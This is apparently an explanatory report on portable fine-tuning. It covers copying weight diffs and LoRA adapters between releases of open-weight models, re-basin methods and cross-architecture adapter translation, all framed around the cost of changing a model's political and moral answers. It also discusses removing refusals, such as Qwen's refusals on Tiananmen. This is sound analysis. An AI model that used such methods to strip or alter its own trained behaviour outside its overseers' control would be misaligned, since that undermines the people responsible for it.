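# Portable fine-tuning and the cost of changing an open-weight model's values

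## What is portable fine-tuning, and when would it be cheap enough to matter?

Portable fine-tuning is a family of methods for taking an adjustment made to one language model and applying it to another, with little or no new training. *Portable Reward Tuning* (2025) notes that every model goes out of date, and that users who replace it then have to pay for the same fine-tuning again.

The methods matter most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run on their own computers and modify. One thing users may want to change is how the model answers moral and political questions, which is the kind of adjustment discussed here. Such an adjustment might be cheap but might not last, for reasons that depend on what a model consists of and which part of it the adjustment changes.

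### Weights, pretraining and post-training

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, passes it through a long series of matrix multiplications, and produces a score for every token that could come next. The numbers in those matrices are the model's weights, or parameters. Leading models now have more than a trillion of them, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines.

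Most of what is in a model's weights comes from pretraining, when the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on over 30 trillion tokens and then about 5 trillion more of higher quality, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but may well follow a question with more questions.

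Post-training is all the later training that shapes how the model answers. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers, one of which a judge preferred. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and a scoring rule rewards some of them. Developers combine these steps differently. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study that follows several models through post-training, lists the steps in that order for OLMo 2 7B, an American research model. The Swiss model Apertus 1.5 8B goes through reinforcement learning before preference optimisation and has a further alignment stage at the end.

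Post-training uses far less text than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens and post-trained on 45 billion, less than 1 per cent as many. For SmolLM3, a small open model, the figures are 8 trillion and 37.5 billion. Token counts are only a rough guide to cost, since reinforcement learning also requires the model to generate many answers. Still, because of this gap, someone who could never afford to build a model can hope to change how one answers.

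### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Each example pairs an input with the answer the trainer wants, and the procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to make that answer's tokens more probable. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the result as Φ₀ + ΔΦ, the starting weights plus a change. The diff vector is ΔΦ, the finished weights minus the starting weights. It has one number for every weight in the model, so a full fine-tune of a 175-billion-parameter model produces another 175 billion numbers to store.

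Hu and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, proposed a much smaller way to write the change down. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes an original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, beside it. The adapted model then uses

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, so BA has the same shape as W₀. The trainer chooses a small value for r, the rank. B starts as all zeros, so BA is also zero and the model at first behaves exactly as it did before. B and A together form the adapter. After training, the user can add BA to W₀ permanently, which leaves a model of the original size and speed, or keep the adapter in its own file and swap it for another.

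Hu and colleagues' largest example was GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, where d and k can both be 12,288. One such matrix holds 12,288 × 12,288 = 150,994,944 weights. At rank 4, B and A hold 49,152 numbers each, or 98,304 in total, which is 1,536 times fewer. The reduction over the whole model was larger still, because the team adapted only two of the matrices in each layer. The file stored for each variant shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The memory needed for training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, so LoRA lets smaller machines train variants. But training speed rose by only about 25 per cent, so training still takes most of the time it took before.

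An adapter is also not quite a compressed copy of a full fine-tune. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* found that matrices trained with LoRA contain strong new directions that full fine-tuning does not produce, and that these directions cause most of the model's forgetting during LoRA training.

Portability is difficult because training fits BA to one particular W₀. Each new version of the model has a different W₀, which the old correction may not suit. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025) warns of a significant drop in performance when a user applies an old adapter directly to an updated base model. But *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) reports that adding a full diff vector from an older version to a newer base model often gave results close to those of fine-tuning the newer model directly. Other methods translate the adapter to suit the new model or generate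 a new one.

### Logits

It is also possible to leave the new model's weights alone and correct its output as it generates. The place to do this is the logits, the scores that the model gives to every possible next token before they become probabilities. If token i has the logit zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose someone asks a model a yes-or-no question on a disputed political matter, and the model gives "No" a logit of 3 and "Yes" a logit of 1 (invented numbers, ignoring all other tokens). "No" then has a probability of 88 per cent. Add 3 to the logit for "Yes", and "Yes" has 73 per cent.

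*Portable Reward Tuning* sets out to improve on an approach in which the user runs the old model and its fine-tuned version alongside the new model, and uses the old pair's outputs to correct the new model's probabilities. That approach avoids fine-tuning the new model but requires running three models for every answer. *Portable Reward Tuning* instead trains a separate reward model to supply the correction. This reduces the compute needed for each answer, but the new model must share the reward model's vocabulary so that the scores match its tokens.

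### What counts as a value

Value adaptation means changing how a model answers moral, political or otherwise contested questions, rather than teaching it a skill such as writing database queries. "Values" here means a pattern of answers that anyone can observe by asking the model questions. The word implies nothing about what, if anything, the model believes.

For *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*, CBS News reporters asked Qwen whether there are forced labour camps for Uyghurs in China. Qwen answered that there are none, and that Xinjiang has vocational training centres. It often refused to answer questions about the killing of protesters at Tiananmen Square in 1989, and reminded the user that questions should comply with the law.

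"Contested" therefore has to cover factual disputes as well as moral ones, since human rights organisations and international bodies have documented the forced labour and Beijing disputes the record. Refusing to answer is also a separate behaviour from giving a slanted answer. A fine-tune could remove the refusals and leave the slant, so the refusal rate alone is a poor measure of whether someone has changed a model's values.

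A value profile is a coherent set of answers that someone wants a model to give. A German newspaper, an Indonesian ministry and a Catholic school network would presumably want different profiles. The "Westernized" Qwen that the Israeli startup Hirundo has announced also has a value profile, and a buyer elsewhere may not like it any more than the original's.

### The maintenance problem

Profiles and new models multiply the work:

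total cost = cost per adaptation × number of value profiles × number of model releases followed

As an invented example, an organisation that maintains 5 profiles, adapts each to 6 releases a year and pays $2,500 per adaptation has a yearly bill of 2,500 × 5 × 6 = $75,000. A school with one profile that changes its model once a year pays $2,500, so it hardly has a maintenance problem. Maintenance costs are a burden for organisations that serve many groups or insist on the newest model.

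The formula also overstates the cost because it assumes that every adaptation starts from nothing. Say the invented $2,500 consists of $1,500 for preparing the training examples, $500 for the training run and $500 for testing the result. When the next model comes out, the organisation can reuse the examples and run the same training again. We also assume that a portable method can replace each repeat run with a $50 transfer.

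| Approach (invented figures, one year) | Preparing examples | Training or transfer | Testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start afresh for every release | $45,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $75,000 |
| Reuse the examples, retrain each time | $7,500 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $37,500 |
| Train once per profile, then transfer | $7,500 | $3,750 | $15,000 | $26,250 |

Portable fine-tuning saves 30 per cent compared with retraining on the original training examples, even though each transfer costs a tenth of a training run. It saves 65 per cent compared with starting afresh, but the retraining row is the fairer comparison because a competent user would have kept the examples.

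Portability is worth more where training runs are expensive, or where someone has the fine-tuned weights but not the training examples, as with a model downloaded from a stranger. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) describes a transfer method that needs neither retraining nor additional data, and argues that it could help organisations with limited resources keep up. It also says that users must keep monitoring and validating the models they update, and no transfer method reduces the cost of that testing.

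### Who would care

The first group to consider is adopters, the firms and institutions that put someone else's model into a product. According to CBS News, Uber Eats has built search and delivery functions on Qwen, and Airbnb relies on it heavily for customer service. Tiananmen is unlikely to come up often in either use. But answers on such subjects are much of the reason a newsroom, a school or a public library would use a model.

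The original developers have a stake because someone can modify their released weights to make a derivative model that gives answers they would never have approved. A government may worry that a foreign model will spread a foreign state's official positions to its citizens, or that its own developers' models will circulate abroad with its official positions removed. *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), predicts that the spread of Chinese open-weight models will affect AI governance, AI safety and who relies on whom for technology.

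That spread is large on every available measure, though every measure is incomplete. Yicai Global reported in *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* that six of the top nine models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models from many companies, were Chinese. In the week to 22 November 2026, those six handled 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, or 53 per cent. These figures exclude traffic that goes directly to developers, cloud platforms or companies' own machines, so they are not an estimate of world market share.

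Qwen models had about 2.045 billion downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, according to 2026 figures relayed by CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, in *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). (The 3 billion in many headlines is a total across all platforms.) Google's models had 418 million downloads and Meta's had 227 million. Lambert and Brand (2026) explain in *The ATOM Report*, a statistical survey of open models, that download counts don't measure how many people use a model. Automated test systems download the same small model repeatedly, while a company that serves millions of people may download its model once.

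Derivatives are more relevant, since each one is a model that somebody has modified. In a report that Constellation Research quotes, Hugging Face counted 151,448 built on Qwen, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day through the first seven months of 2026. Alibaba itself claims more than 300,000, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). Lambert and Brand, who exclude repackagings and derivatives with five downloads or fewer, found that 69 per cent of new derivatives in February 2026 were built on Qwen. These counts show that modifying a Chinese open-weight model is already routine, but they don't separate value adaptation from ordinary skill training, which probably accounts for most derivatives.

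### Three tests for "cheap enough to matter"

Portable fine-tuning has to be affordable for an ordinary organisation with no AI laboratory of its own, such as a mid-sized company, a newspaper, a university department or a ministry. A reasonable limit is a sum that a department head could approve, so thousands of dollars or perhaps the low tens of thousands. That sum has to cover staff time and testing, so a quoted price for computing alone is not enough to judge by.

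The work also has to be finished before the next model makes it obsolete. By Lambert and Brand's dates, Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, Qwen3 in April 2025 and Qwen3.5 in February 2026, gaps of seven and ten months, with an update to Qwen3 in between. Users of the newest models switch faster than that. In Yicai Global's November ranking, a revision of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash carried 65 trillion tokens a week, against 15.4 trillion for the plain V4.1-Flash. But Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma each kept about 10 per cent of new derivatives through a year with few new releases, so many people are still content to build on older models. An adaptation that takes three months may be good enough for them, but it would be useless to someone who follows every DeepSeek revision.

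Finally, the result has to be reliable enough for a buyer or a regulator to accept. At a minimum, the new answers should survive a rewording of the question, the model should be as competent as before at everything else, and an outsider should be able to check both. How strict the standard is beyond that depends on the buyer or regulator. A newspaper whose editors read every draft can tolerate an occasional slanted answer. An education ministry approving a model for schools would need evidence for the exact version pupils use, including after each transfer to a new one, because no editor checks the answers before pupils read them. This requirement makes it harder to meet the price and the deadline, because the easiest way to save money and time on value adaptation is to test it less.

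## Can a fine-tune be copied from one version of a model to the next?

A fine-tune can sometimes be copied to the next version of a model, using one subtraction and one addition per weight. The result is nearly as good as fine-tuning the new model directly for some neighbouring releases, but the same arithmetic wrecks the new model for others. Neither the version numbers nor the file sizes indicate in advance which will happen.

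### The arithmetic

Write the source model's diff vector as Δ_s = m_s′ − m_s, its weights after fine-tuning minus its weights before. If m_t stands for the weights of the new model, the target, then the copied fine-tune is

m_t + Δ_s

Suppose one weight was 0.40 in the old model and fine-tuning raised it to 0.46. Its entry in the diff vector is +0.06. If the same weight is 0.43 in the new model, copying the fine-tune adds 0.06 and makes it 0.49. A script does this for every weight, with no training run or training examples.

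The method assumes that fine-tuning the new model on the same examples would have changed it in roughly the same way, so that m_s′ − m_s ≈ m_t′ − m_t. If that is wrong, the user gets no error message, because the addition only requires the two sets of weights to have the same shape.

The idea comes from work on combining several fine-tunes of one model. Ilharco and colleagues introduced diff vectors in 2023 under the name "task vectors". The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a user can add several task vectors to the original model to give it several skills, or subtract one to weaken an unwanted behaviour such as toxicity. These operations usually start from the model the task vectors were learned on. Moving a task vector to a later release is riskier because the model's other weights have changed.

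### Llama 3.0 to Llama 3.1, and back

In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Pin-Jie Lin of Virginia Tech and colleagues tested copying a fine-tune between releases. They took the diff between Meta's Llama 3.0 8B base model and its Instruct version, which contains all of Meta's post-training for that release, and added it to the Llama 3.1 8B base. They also added the 3.1 diff to the 3.0 base.

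| Test (per cent) | 3.0 Instruct | 3.1 base | 3.1 base + 3.0 diff | 3.1 Instruct | 3.0 base + 3.1 diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 76.6 | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 | 76.6 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 81.1 | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 | 82.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.8 | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 | 44.7 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 31.5 | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 | 25.9 |
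| ARC-C (reasoning) | 82.4 | 79.2 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 83.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 64.9 | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 | 70.0 |

On IFEval, the copied fine-tune turned a base model that mostly ignored instructions into one that beat Meta's own Instruct model. On MATH, it recovered only about a third of the gain from Meta's post-training. The first column helps explain both results. Apart from IFEval, every score of the 3.1 base with the 3.0 diff is within 1.3 points of the 3.0 Instruct model's score. The 3.0 post-training had taught that model little competition mathematics, so there was little to copy. The 3.1 diff contained more, and raised the 3.0 base's MATH score to 44.7.

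So the comparison with Llama 3.1 Instruct measures both how well the copy worked and how much Meta's post-training had improved, without separating them. Someone who carries their own fine-tune forward cares mainly about how well the copy works.

Lin and colleagues also tried Tülu 3, a set of models that outside researchers post-trained from the Llama 3.1 base. They copied the diff to the 3.0 base after each stage of training. The resulting models scored 71.8 on GSM8K after supervised fine-tuning, 81.1 after preference optimisation and 85.1 after reinforcement learning, compared with 76.2, 84.1 and 87.9 for the original Tülu models. The method therefore doesn't depend on one kind of post-training. The conference version of *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* also reports a gain of 15.7 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from the 3.0 diff.

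Cao, Wu and colleagues at Meta tried the same method on larger models. *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 70B with the 3.0 diff reached about 95 per cent of the Instruct model's average score. The same calculation on their 8B results gives about 90 per cent, with the largest gap on a test of using software tools, where the model with the diff scored 51.9 and the Instruct model scored 82.1. These percentages slightly overstate how well the method works, because they include points that the base model would have scored anyway.

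Cao and colleagues also offer a rule for predicting the outcome, which adds the fine-tune's gain on the old base to the new base's score. For the MATH result in the table, the 3.0 base scored 17.3, so the rule predicts 19.3 + (28.8 − 17.3) = 30.8. The actual score was 29.9. Across more than 500 measurements at each model size, actual scores were about 98 per cent of the predicted ones. The rule works for these two releases, but the fit looks better than it is because easy tests give high scores and hard tests low ones regardless of changes to the weights.

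### Copying a specialised fine-tune

Copying Meta's whole post-training is a favorable test because the weight diff is large and changes almost everything about how the model answers. Value adaptation usually makes a narrower change to a model that already follows instructions.

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3.0 8B Instruct on Malagasy (about 15,000 examples), Sinhala (about 15,000) and Turkish (about 17,000). They then added the weight changes from each copy to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On a translated version of MMLU, scores rose from 27.6 to 32.3 per cent in Malagasy and from 27.7 to 43.2 per cent in Turkish, but fell from 33.0 to 32.3 per cent in Sinhala.

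The new model was already better at Sinhala than the old fine-tuned model, which had scored only 29.0, and this explains the Sinhala result. The Turkish score was the same as the fine-tuned 3.0 model's, so the user kept the old adaptation but gained nothing in Turkish from the upgrade. The Malagasy model was still weak on questions with four options, where guessing scores about 25 per cent. The team did not report fine-tuning Llama 3.1 directly on these languages, so it is unknown how much of the gain from direct fine-tuning the copy recovered.

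Cao and colleagues took a medical fine-tune of Llama 3 8B that someone else had released and copied it to the Llama 3.1 base. There it scored 90.1 per cent in professional medicine, compared with 93.0 on the original base and 77.2 for Meta's general-purpose Llama 3 Instruct. Its anatomy score fell from 88.9 to 84.4, but its score for following instructions rose from 52.3 to 75.4 because of the newer base.

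Adding half of the medical diff and half of the Llama 3.1 Instruct diff improved general scores but lowered the anatomy score to 75.6, barely above the 74.8 of a model with no medical training. A user who wants to keep a specialised adaptation can't simply average it with the newest general post-training.

The strength of a single diff seems to matter less. Cao and colleagues multiplied the 3.0 diff by factors from 0.5 to 1.5 before adding it to the 3.1 base. Performance changed gradually and mostly peaked near a factor of 1, so users can start by adding the diff unscaled.

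### A case where copying fails

Llama 3.0 and 3.1 were compatible, but that is little evidence about other pairs. For a controlled test, Lin and colleagues treated five checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B as separate releases. Checkpoints are copies of the weights saved during training, and OLMo's developers published those from pretraining. Checkpoints 1, 2 and 3 come from the long first stage of pretraining on general web text, after 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps. Checkpoints 4 and 5 come from 6,000 and 12,000 steps into the short second stage, which used higher-quality and more technical text.

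The team fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same 220,000 mathematics examples and added each of the five diffs to the other four checkpoints. The table gives GSM8K scores.

| Diff added | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 | Checkpoint 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| From checkpoint 1 | – | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| From checkpoint 2 | 19.0 | – | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
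| From checkpoint 3 | 14.3 | 25.0 | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| From checkpoint 4 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
| From checkpoint 5 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
| Fine-tuned directly | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

Checkpoint 5 scores 65.5 without fine-tuning. Adding the diff from checkpoint 4 raises its score to 77.1, slightly better than its own fine-tuning does. Adding the diff from checkpoint 1 lowers it to 19.6, so a fine-tune meant to improve the model's mathematics removed most of its existing ability. The prediction rule from Cao and colleagues only holds when the models are already compatible. It gives 76.7 for the transfer from checkpoint 4, which is almost exact, but 97.4 for the transfer from checkpoint 1, where the actual score was 19.6.

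Early checkpoints gained little from any copied diff. The best one took checkpoint 1 from 13.2 to 19.0, a recovered lift of 18 per cent, and checkpoint 3 from 24.4 to 39.8, or 43 per cent. Lin and colleagues conclude that only a sufficiently capable model can make good use of a copied fine-tune. They may be right, but their two strongest checkpoints are also neighbours from the same training stage, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of capability from the effect of closeness.

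Whether the damage showed also depended on the test. The diff from checkpoint 1 more than halved checkpoint 4's GSM8K score but raised its score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 11.6 to 19.2. A user who tested the model only on competition problems would have missed the damage.

In another trial, the team added the diff of OLMo 2's complete post-training to checkpoint 3. IFEval rose from 15.7 to 68.3, not far below the finished model's 75.6. GSM8K rose from 24.4 to only 40.2, compared with 85.3 for the finished model. This is probably because the model learns to follow instructions mostly in post-training, but learns much of its mathematics in the second stage of pretraining, which checkpoint 3 had not been through. The result is mildly encouraging for value adaptation, which also changes how a model answers more than what it can do, but separate tests are needed to show whether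 values transfer as skills do.

Anyone who still has the training examples can fix a badly performing copy with further fine-tuning. Checkpoint 5 scored 19.6 with the diff from checkpoint 1 added. Further fine-tuning raised that to 78.6, about three points higher than fine-tuning checkpoint 5 without the diff. Starting from a copied diff also reduced the number of steps needed to reach a good score, though training was still needed.

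### Linear mode connectivity

Lin and colleagues propose that copying works when the two models are linearly connected. To see what this means, take two models of the same shape with weights θ_A and θ_B and mix them:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B

The mixture is model A at α = 0, model B at α = 1, and the average of the two models' weights at α = 0.5. If every mixture in between works about as well as A and B, the two models have linear mode connectivity. Researchers picture the possible weight settings as a landscape whose height is the model's error. Connected models lie in the same valley, or basin, while a ridge of higher error separates unconnected ones.

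If two models share a loss basin, the same small change to their weights could plausibly improve both. When a ridge of higher loss separates them, a change that lowers one model's loss may raise or lower the other's.

The OLMo table broadly fits this explanation. Transfers among checkpoints 1 to 3 generally improved performance, as did transfers between checkpoints 4 and 5, while transfers between the two groups often reduced it. But Lin and colleagues infer linear connectivity from which transfers worked, which is weaker evidence than measuring the error of the mixtures directly. Linear connectivity also can't be the whole explanation, because it is the same in both directions and the transfers were not. The diff from checkpoint 3 improved checkpoint 4 by about four points, while the diff from checkpoint 4 made checkpoint 3 slightly worse, so the target model's existing abilities must matter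 too.

### Re-basin: putting the units in the same order

Copying a fine-tune between separately pretrained models has a more basic problem. Adding a diff assumes that a given weight has the same function in both models, and nothing in separate training makes that likely.

The units inside a layer of a neural network have no natural order. Swap two of them, make the matching swap in the next layer, and the network computes exactly what it did before. In symbols, if P is a matrix that reorders units, then replacing

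W_ℓ with PW_ℓ, and W_ℓ₊₁ with W_ℓ₊₁Pᵀ

leaves the output unchanged, because PᵀP cancels out (the layer's bias terms need the same reordering). Imagine that unit 1 of an old model responds to negation and unit 2 to dates, while the new model has them the other way round. A diff that adjusts how the old model handles negation would then change how the new one handles dates.

Re-basin methods look for the reordering of one model's units that best matches the other's, so that both models lie in the same loss basin. They match units by their weights, one layer at a time, because finding the best reordering of all layers at once is too hard to compute.

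Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, make this harder. Their attention layers, which relate each token to the others, have several separate heads, and a naive reordering mixes up units from different heads. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues address this in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* with a method called TransFusion. It first pairs whole heads by comparing their singular values, numbers that stay the same however the units are ordered. It then reorders units only within each pair of heads, and keeps the order consistent where the network adds a layer's input back to its output. Finally, it applies the reordering to the task vector and adds the result to the new model's unchanged weights.

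TransFusion needs no data, and a user has to match two models only once to carry over any number of fine-tunes. That would suit an organisation with many value profiles. But the gains were small when Rinaldi and colleagues tested it on CLIP, a model that links images and text. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs to classify, the new model scored 49.0 per cent without any fine-tuning. Simply adding the old task vector lowered that score by 7.6 points, while TransFusion raised it by 5.0. On photographs of house numbers, simple addition lowered the score by 22.0 points and TransFusion raised it by 3.6.

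The fine-tuned original scored well above 95 per cent on both sets, so the transfer closed only about a tenth of the gap on EuroSAT. On four text classification tasks, the gains ranged from 2.5 to 6.5 points. Using ten labelled images per class to tune how strongly the task vector was applied to each layer raised the gain on both image sets to about 10 points. Re-basin is therefore better at preventing harm than at preserving a fine-tune. These tests also involve classifiers, which are far simpler than a chatbot answering political questions.

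Later methods try to close the gap with a little data. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) uses the data, without reordering, to work out which direction each weight of the new model would have to move to improve on the task. It then discards the entries of the old task vector that point the other way.

Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, argue that matching single units is too rigid. They compared two image models pretrained on different data and found that both arranged the same inputs in similar patterns, although individual units hardly corresponded. So they rotate the whole pattern of one model onto the other, once for the signals entering each layer and once for the error signals sent back through it during training. They report better results than earlier methods and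 a substantially smaller gap to direct fine-tuning. Unlike reordering, their method also works between models of different widths.

### Adapters after a base update

Loading an old LoRA adapter on a new base model is the same operation as copying a diff vector, because the adapter's matrix product BA is itself a change to the weights. The results are often poor.

Gu, Fu and colleagues tested this in *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates*. They trained an adapter for mathematics on Qwen2-7B, where it scored 81.0 per cent on GSM8K. The same adapter scored 40.0 on Qwen2.5-7B, while a new adapter trained on Qwen2.5 scored 84.9. An adapter for commonsense questions fell from an average of 84.1 to 69.1, and from 73.1 to 18.1 on one set of yes-no questions. Since guessing would score about 50, the model had probably stopped answering those questions in the expected form. But an adapter for programming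 improved from 62.8 to 75.6 on a standard test, as good as a newly trained adapter.

To find the cause, Gu and colleagues compared the internal signals of the fine-tuned old and new models. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and researchers believe the feed-forward part stores much of the model's knowledge. The attention signals looked similar in both versions, but the feed-forward signals differed, and some layers had reversed their effect on the strength of the signal. Continued pretraining seems to have rearranged the stored knowledge while largely preserving how the model relates tokens to one another, so an adapter that relies on the old arrangement no longer matches the model.

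Trans-PEFT, the proposed remedy, changes how the old adapter is trained. At each training step, it either switches off random units inside a feed-forward part or skips some feed-forward parts entirely. The best rate for skipping was one in five. Because any particular piece of stored knowledge may be unavailable during training, the adapter has to rely more on attention.

Adapters trained this way scored 84.6 on GSM8K after the move to Qwen2.5, practically the same as retraining. They averaged 84.3 on the commonsense questions, but the score on yes-no questions recovered only to 63.3. An average can hide a failure like that, and in value adaptation the failed category might be the most important one.

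The user must take this precaution before the new model exists, so it can't repair an ordinary adapter that was trained without it. Gu and colleagues also limit their claim to updates made by continued pretraining. They consider direct transfer infeasible when the developer pretrains from scratch, as between Llama 2 and Llama 3.

It is not clear why Meta's diffs from Llama 3.0 worked so well on Llama 3.1 when these adapters from Qwen2 did not work on Qwen2.5. The Qwen update may have changed the weights more. The strong new directions that LoRA training creates may also make an adapter more fragile. Telling these explanations apart would require testing both kinds of fine-tune on the same pair of models.

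A more recent test on a small update agrees with the Qwen2 result. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Heirloom*, trained adapters for 19 people to predict which of 15 tags each person would give a film. Tagging films is a matter of personal judgement, so it resembles value adaptation more than arithmetic does. They then copied the adapters from Qwen3-4B to an updated version, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has the same architecture and vocabulary. Accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average, and it fell for 18 of the 19 people.

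The average also understates how much changed. The new personal models got wrong 23 per cent of the questions that the old ones had answered correctly, and new correct answers elsewhere only partly offset these errors. A newspaper that had approved its old model's answers one by one would have to approve the new model's answers again.

### Newer models and mixtures of experts

Most tests from 2026 copied fine-tunes between models in the same family. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 to imitate another model's outputs, then copied the resulting weight changes to other variants of the same model. Changes from the Thinking version worked as well as training the recipient directly, but changes from the Instruct version did slightly worse on unfamiliar tasks.

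*Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) tests whether a fine-tune can be copied to a different type of model. Diffusion language models refine many tokens at once instead of writing one after another, but developers often build them by retraining an ordinary model. The study added the instruction-tuning diff of Qwen2.5-7B to Dream-7B, a diffusion model descended from the same base, and ran similar tests with newer families including Gemma 4 and Ministral 3. Where a diffusion model already had its own instruction tuning, adding the diff improved results on all nine benchmarks. Apparently, a fine-tune can still transfer between models with a common ancestor after a large change in how one of them generates text.

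The change can also be copied in the opposite direction, from a base model to its instruction-tuned version. To build a model for the Hassaniya dialect of Arabic, *Enemray* (2026) trained a base model on the dialect and added 0.7 times the resulting change in weights to the instruction-tuned version of the same base. The model therefore did not have to be taught to follow instructions again. According to the paper, the two models must share an origin.

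Mixture-of-experts models are the largest gap in the evidence. They split the feed-forward parts into many blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Many of the biggest open-weight models, including DeepSeek's, have this design. The Llama and OLMo models in the experiments above are all dense, meaning every token passes through all the weights.

Copying a fine-tune may not work if the model's experts have changed. A fine-tune of one expert is useful only if the new model's router still sends the same kind of token there. If the number of experts changes, the old diff vector can't be added to the new weights at all. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a move from 128 experts to 320, with no one-to-one match between old and new. The developers carried over 5.69 billion of the new model's 250 billion weights and started the experts from random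 values. They were trying to save on pretraining, but a diff vector for the old experts would also have had no matching weights in the new model.

### What copying requires

The two models must have the same architecture, down to the shape of every array of weights that the fine-tune changed. Cao and colleagues say the models must match in their number of layers, number of attention heads, dimensions and tokeniser, which splits text into tokens. New generations often don't meet this condition. Chen and colleagues report that between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B, the number of layers fell from 36 to 32, three in four attention layers changed to a different kind, and the vocabulary grew from about 152,000 tokens to 248,000. Subtracting and adding weights can't carry a fine-tune between different architectures, so other methods are needed.

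The user also needs either the source model's weights from before and after fine-tuning or the adapter file. People who did the fine-tuning themselves will have both sets of weights. Someone who downloads another person's fine-tuned model has to find out exactly which release it started from, because subtracting the wrong release's weights adds the difference between the two releases to the diff.

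Related pretraining is the hardest condition to check. It usually means that the developer made the new model by training the old one further, or that both were trained from the same base model, and developers don't always disclose this. Related pretraining also doesn't guarantee that a copy will work, since some copies between OLMo checkpoints failed badly even though all the checkpoints came from a single training run.

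In practice, the user has to copy the fine-tune and test the result. The test needs to cover general ability as well as the adapted behaviour. It also needs to compare the old and new models' answers question by question, because the film-tagging adapters lost far more correct answers than was apparent from their average score.

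## Can a fine-tune be carried to a model with a different architecture?

Several methods carry a fine-tune to a model with a different architecture. The method with the best reported results needs examples and a training run for every new model. Methods that use only the two models' weights are quick, but judging by the published figures, they often leave the new model almost unchanged.

### Why addition fails

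A fine-tune's changes, whether stored in full or as an adapter, can be added only to weight matrices of the same shape. They can't be carried over by addition from, for example, a small model with a 1,536 × 1,536 attention matrix to a larger one with a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix. The fine-tune makes about 2.4 million changes to the small matrix, the larger matrix has about 9.4 million weights, and there is no rule for matching changes to weights. If the larger model also has more layers, it isn't obvious where the changes to layer 10 should go either.

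Equal shapes would not be enough to carry a fine-tune across, because separately trained models organise the same features differently. The methods below treat this as a difference in activations, the lists of numbers each layer produces from a text. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each list has 4,096 numbers (*Command-V*, 2025). A feature of the text, such as whether it is a question about politics, tends to appear as a direction, a particular combination of many of these numbers, and the combination differs from model to model.

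Layers don't match one to one either. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) fitted maps between the activations of language models for 42 source-target pairs. Early layers matched early layers and late layers matched late layers, but a layer typically corresponded to several layers of the other model. A translation method therefore has to determine which layers correspond as well as which directions do.

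### Translating an adapter through the weights

Two methods translate an adapter using only the weights of the two models. Both start from the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as

W = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are input directions, the columns of U are output directions, and Σ holds a strength for each pair, ordered from strongest to weakest. When the input contains the first direction in V, the matrix produces the first direction in U, multiplied by the first strength. The other pairs work the same way.

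*LoRA-X* (Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues, 2025) restricts the adapter in advance to make it easier to move. Training may change only the strengths of the strongest pairs of directions, typically 320. The adapter can then strengthen or weaken what the model already does, but it can't add new directions. To move it, the user rewrites the change in terms of the new model's directions, with a fitted conversion if the sizes differ. The method also measures how much the two models' directions overlap and leaves out the parts that are too dissimilar. Unlike plain copying, this gives the user some warning of trouble.

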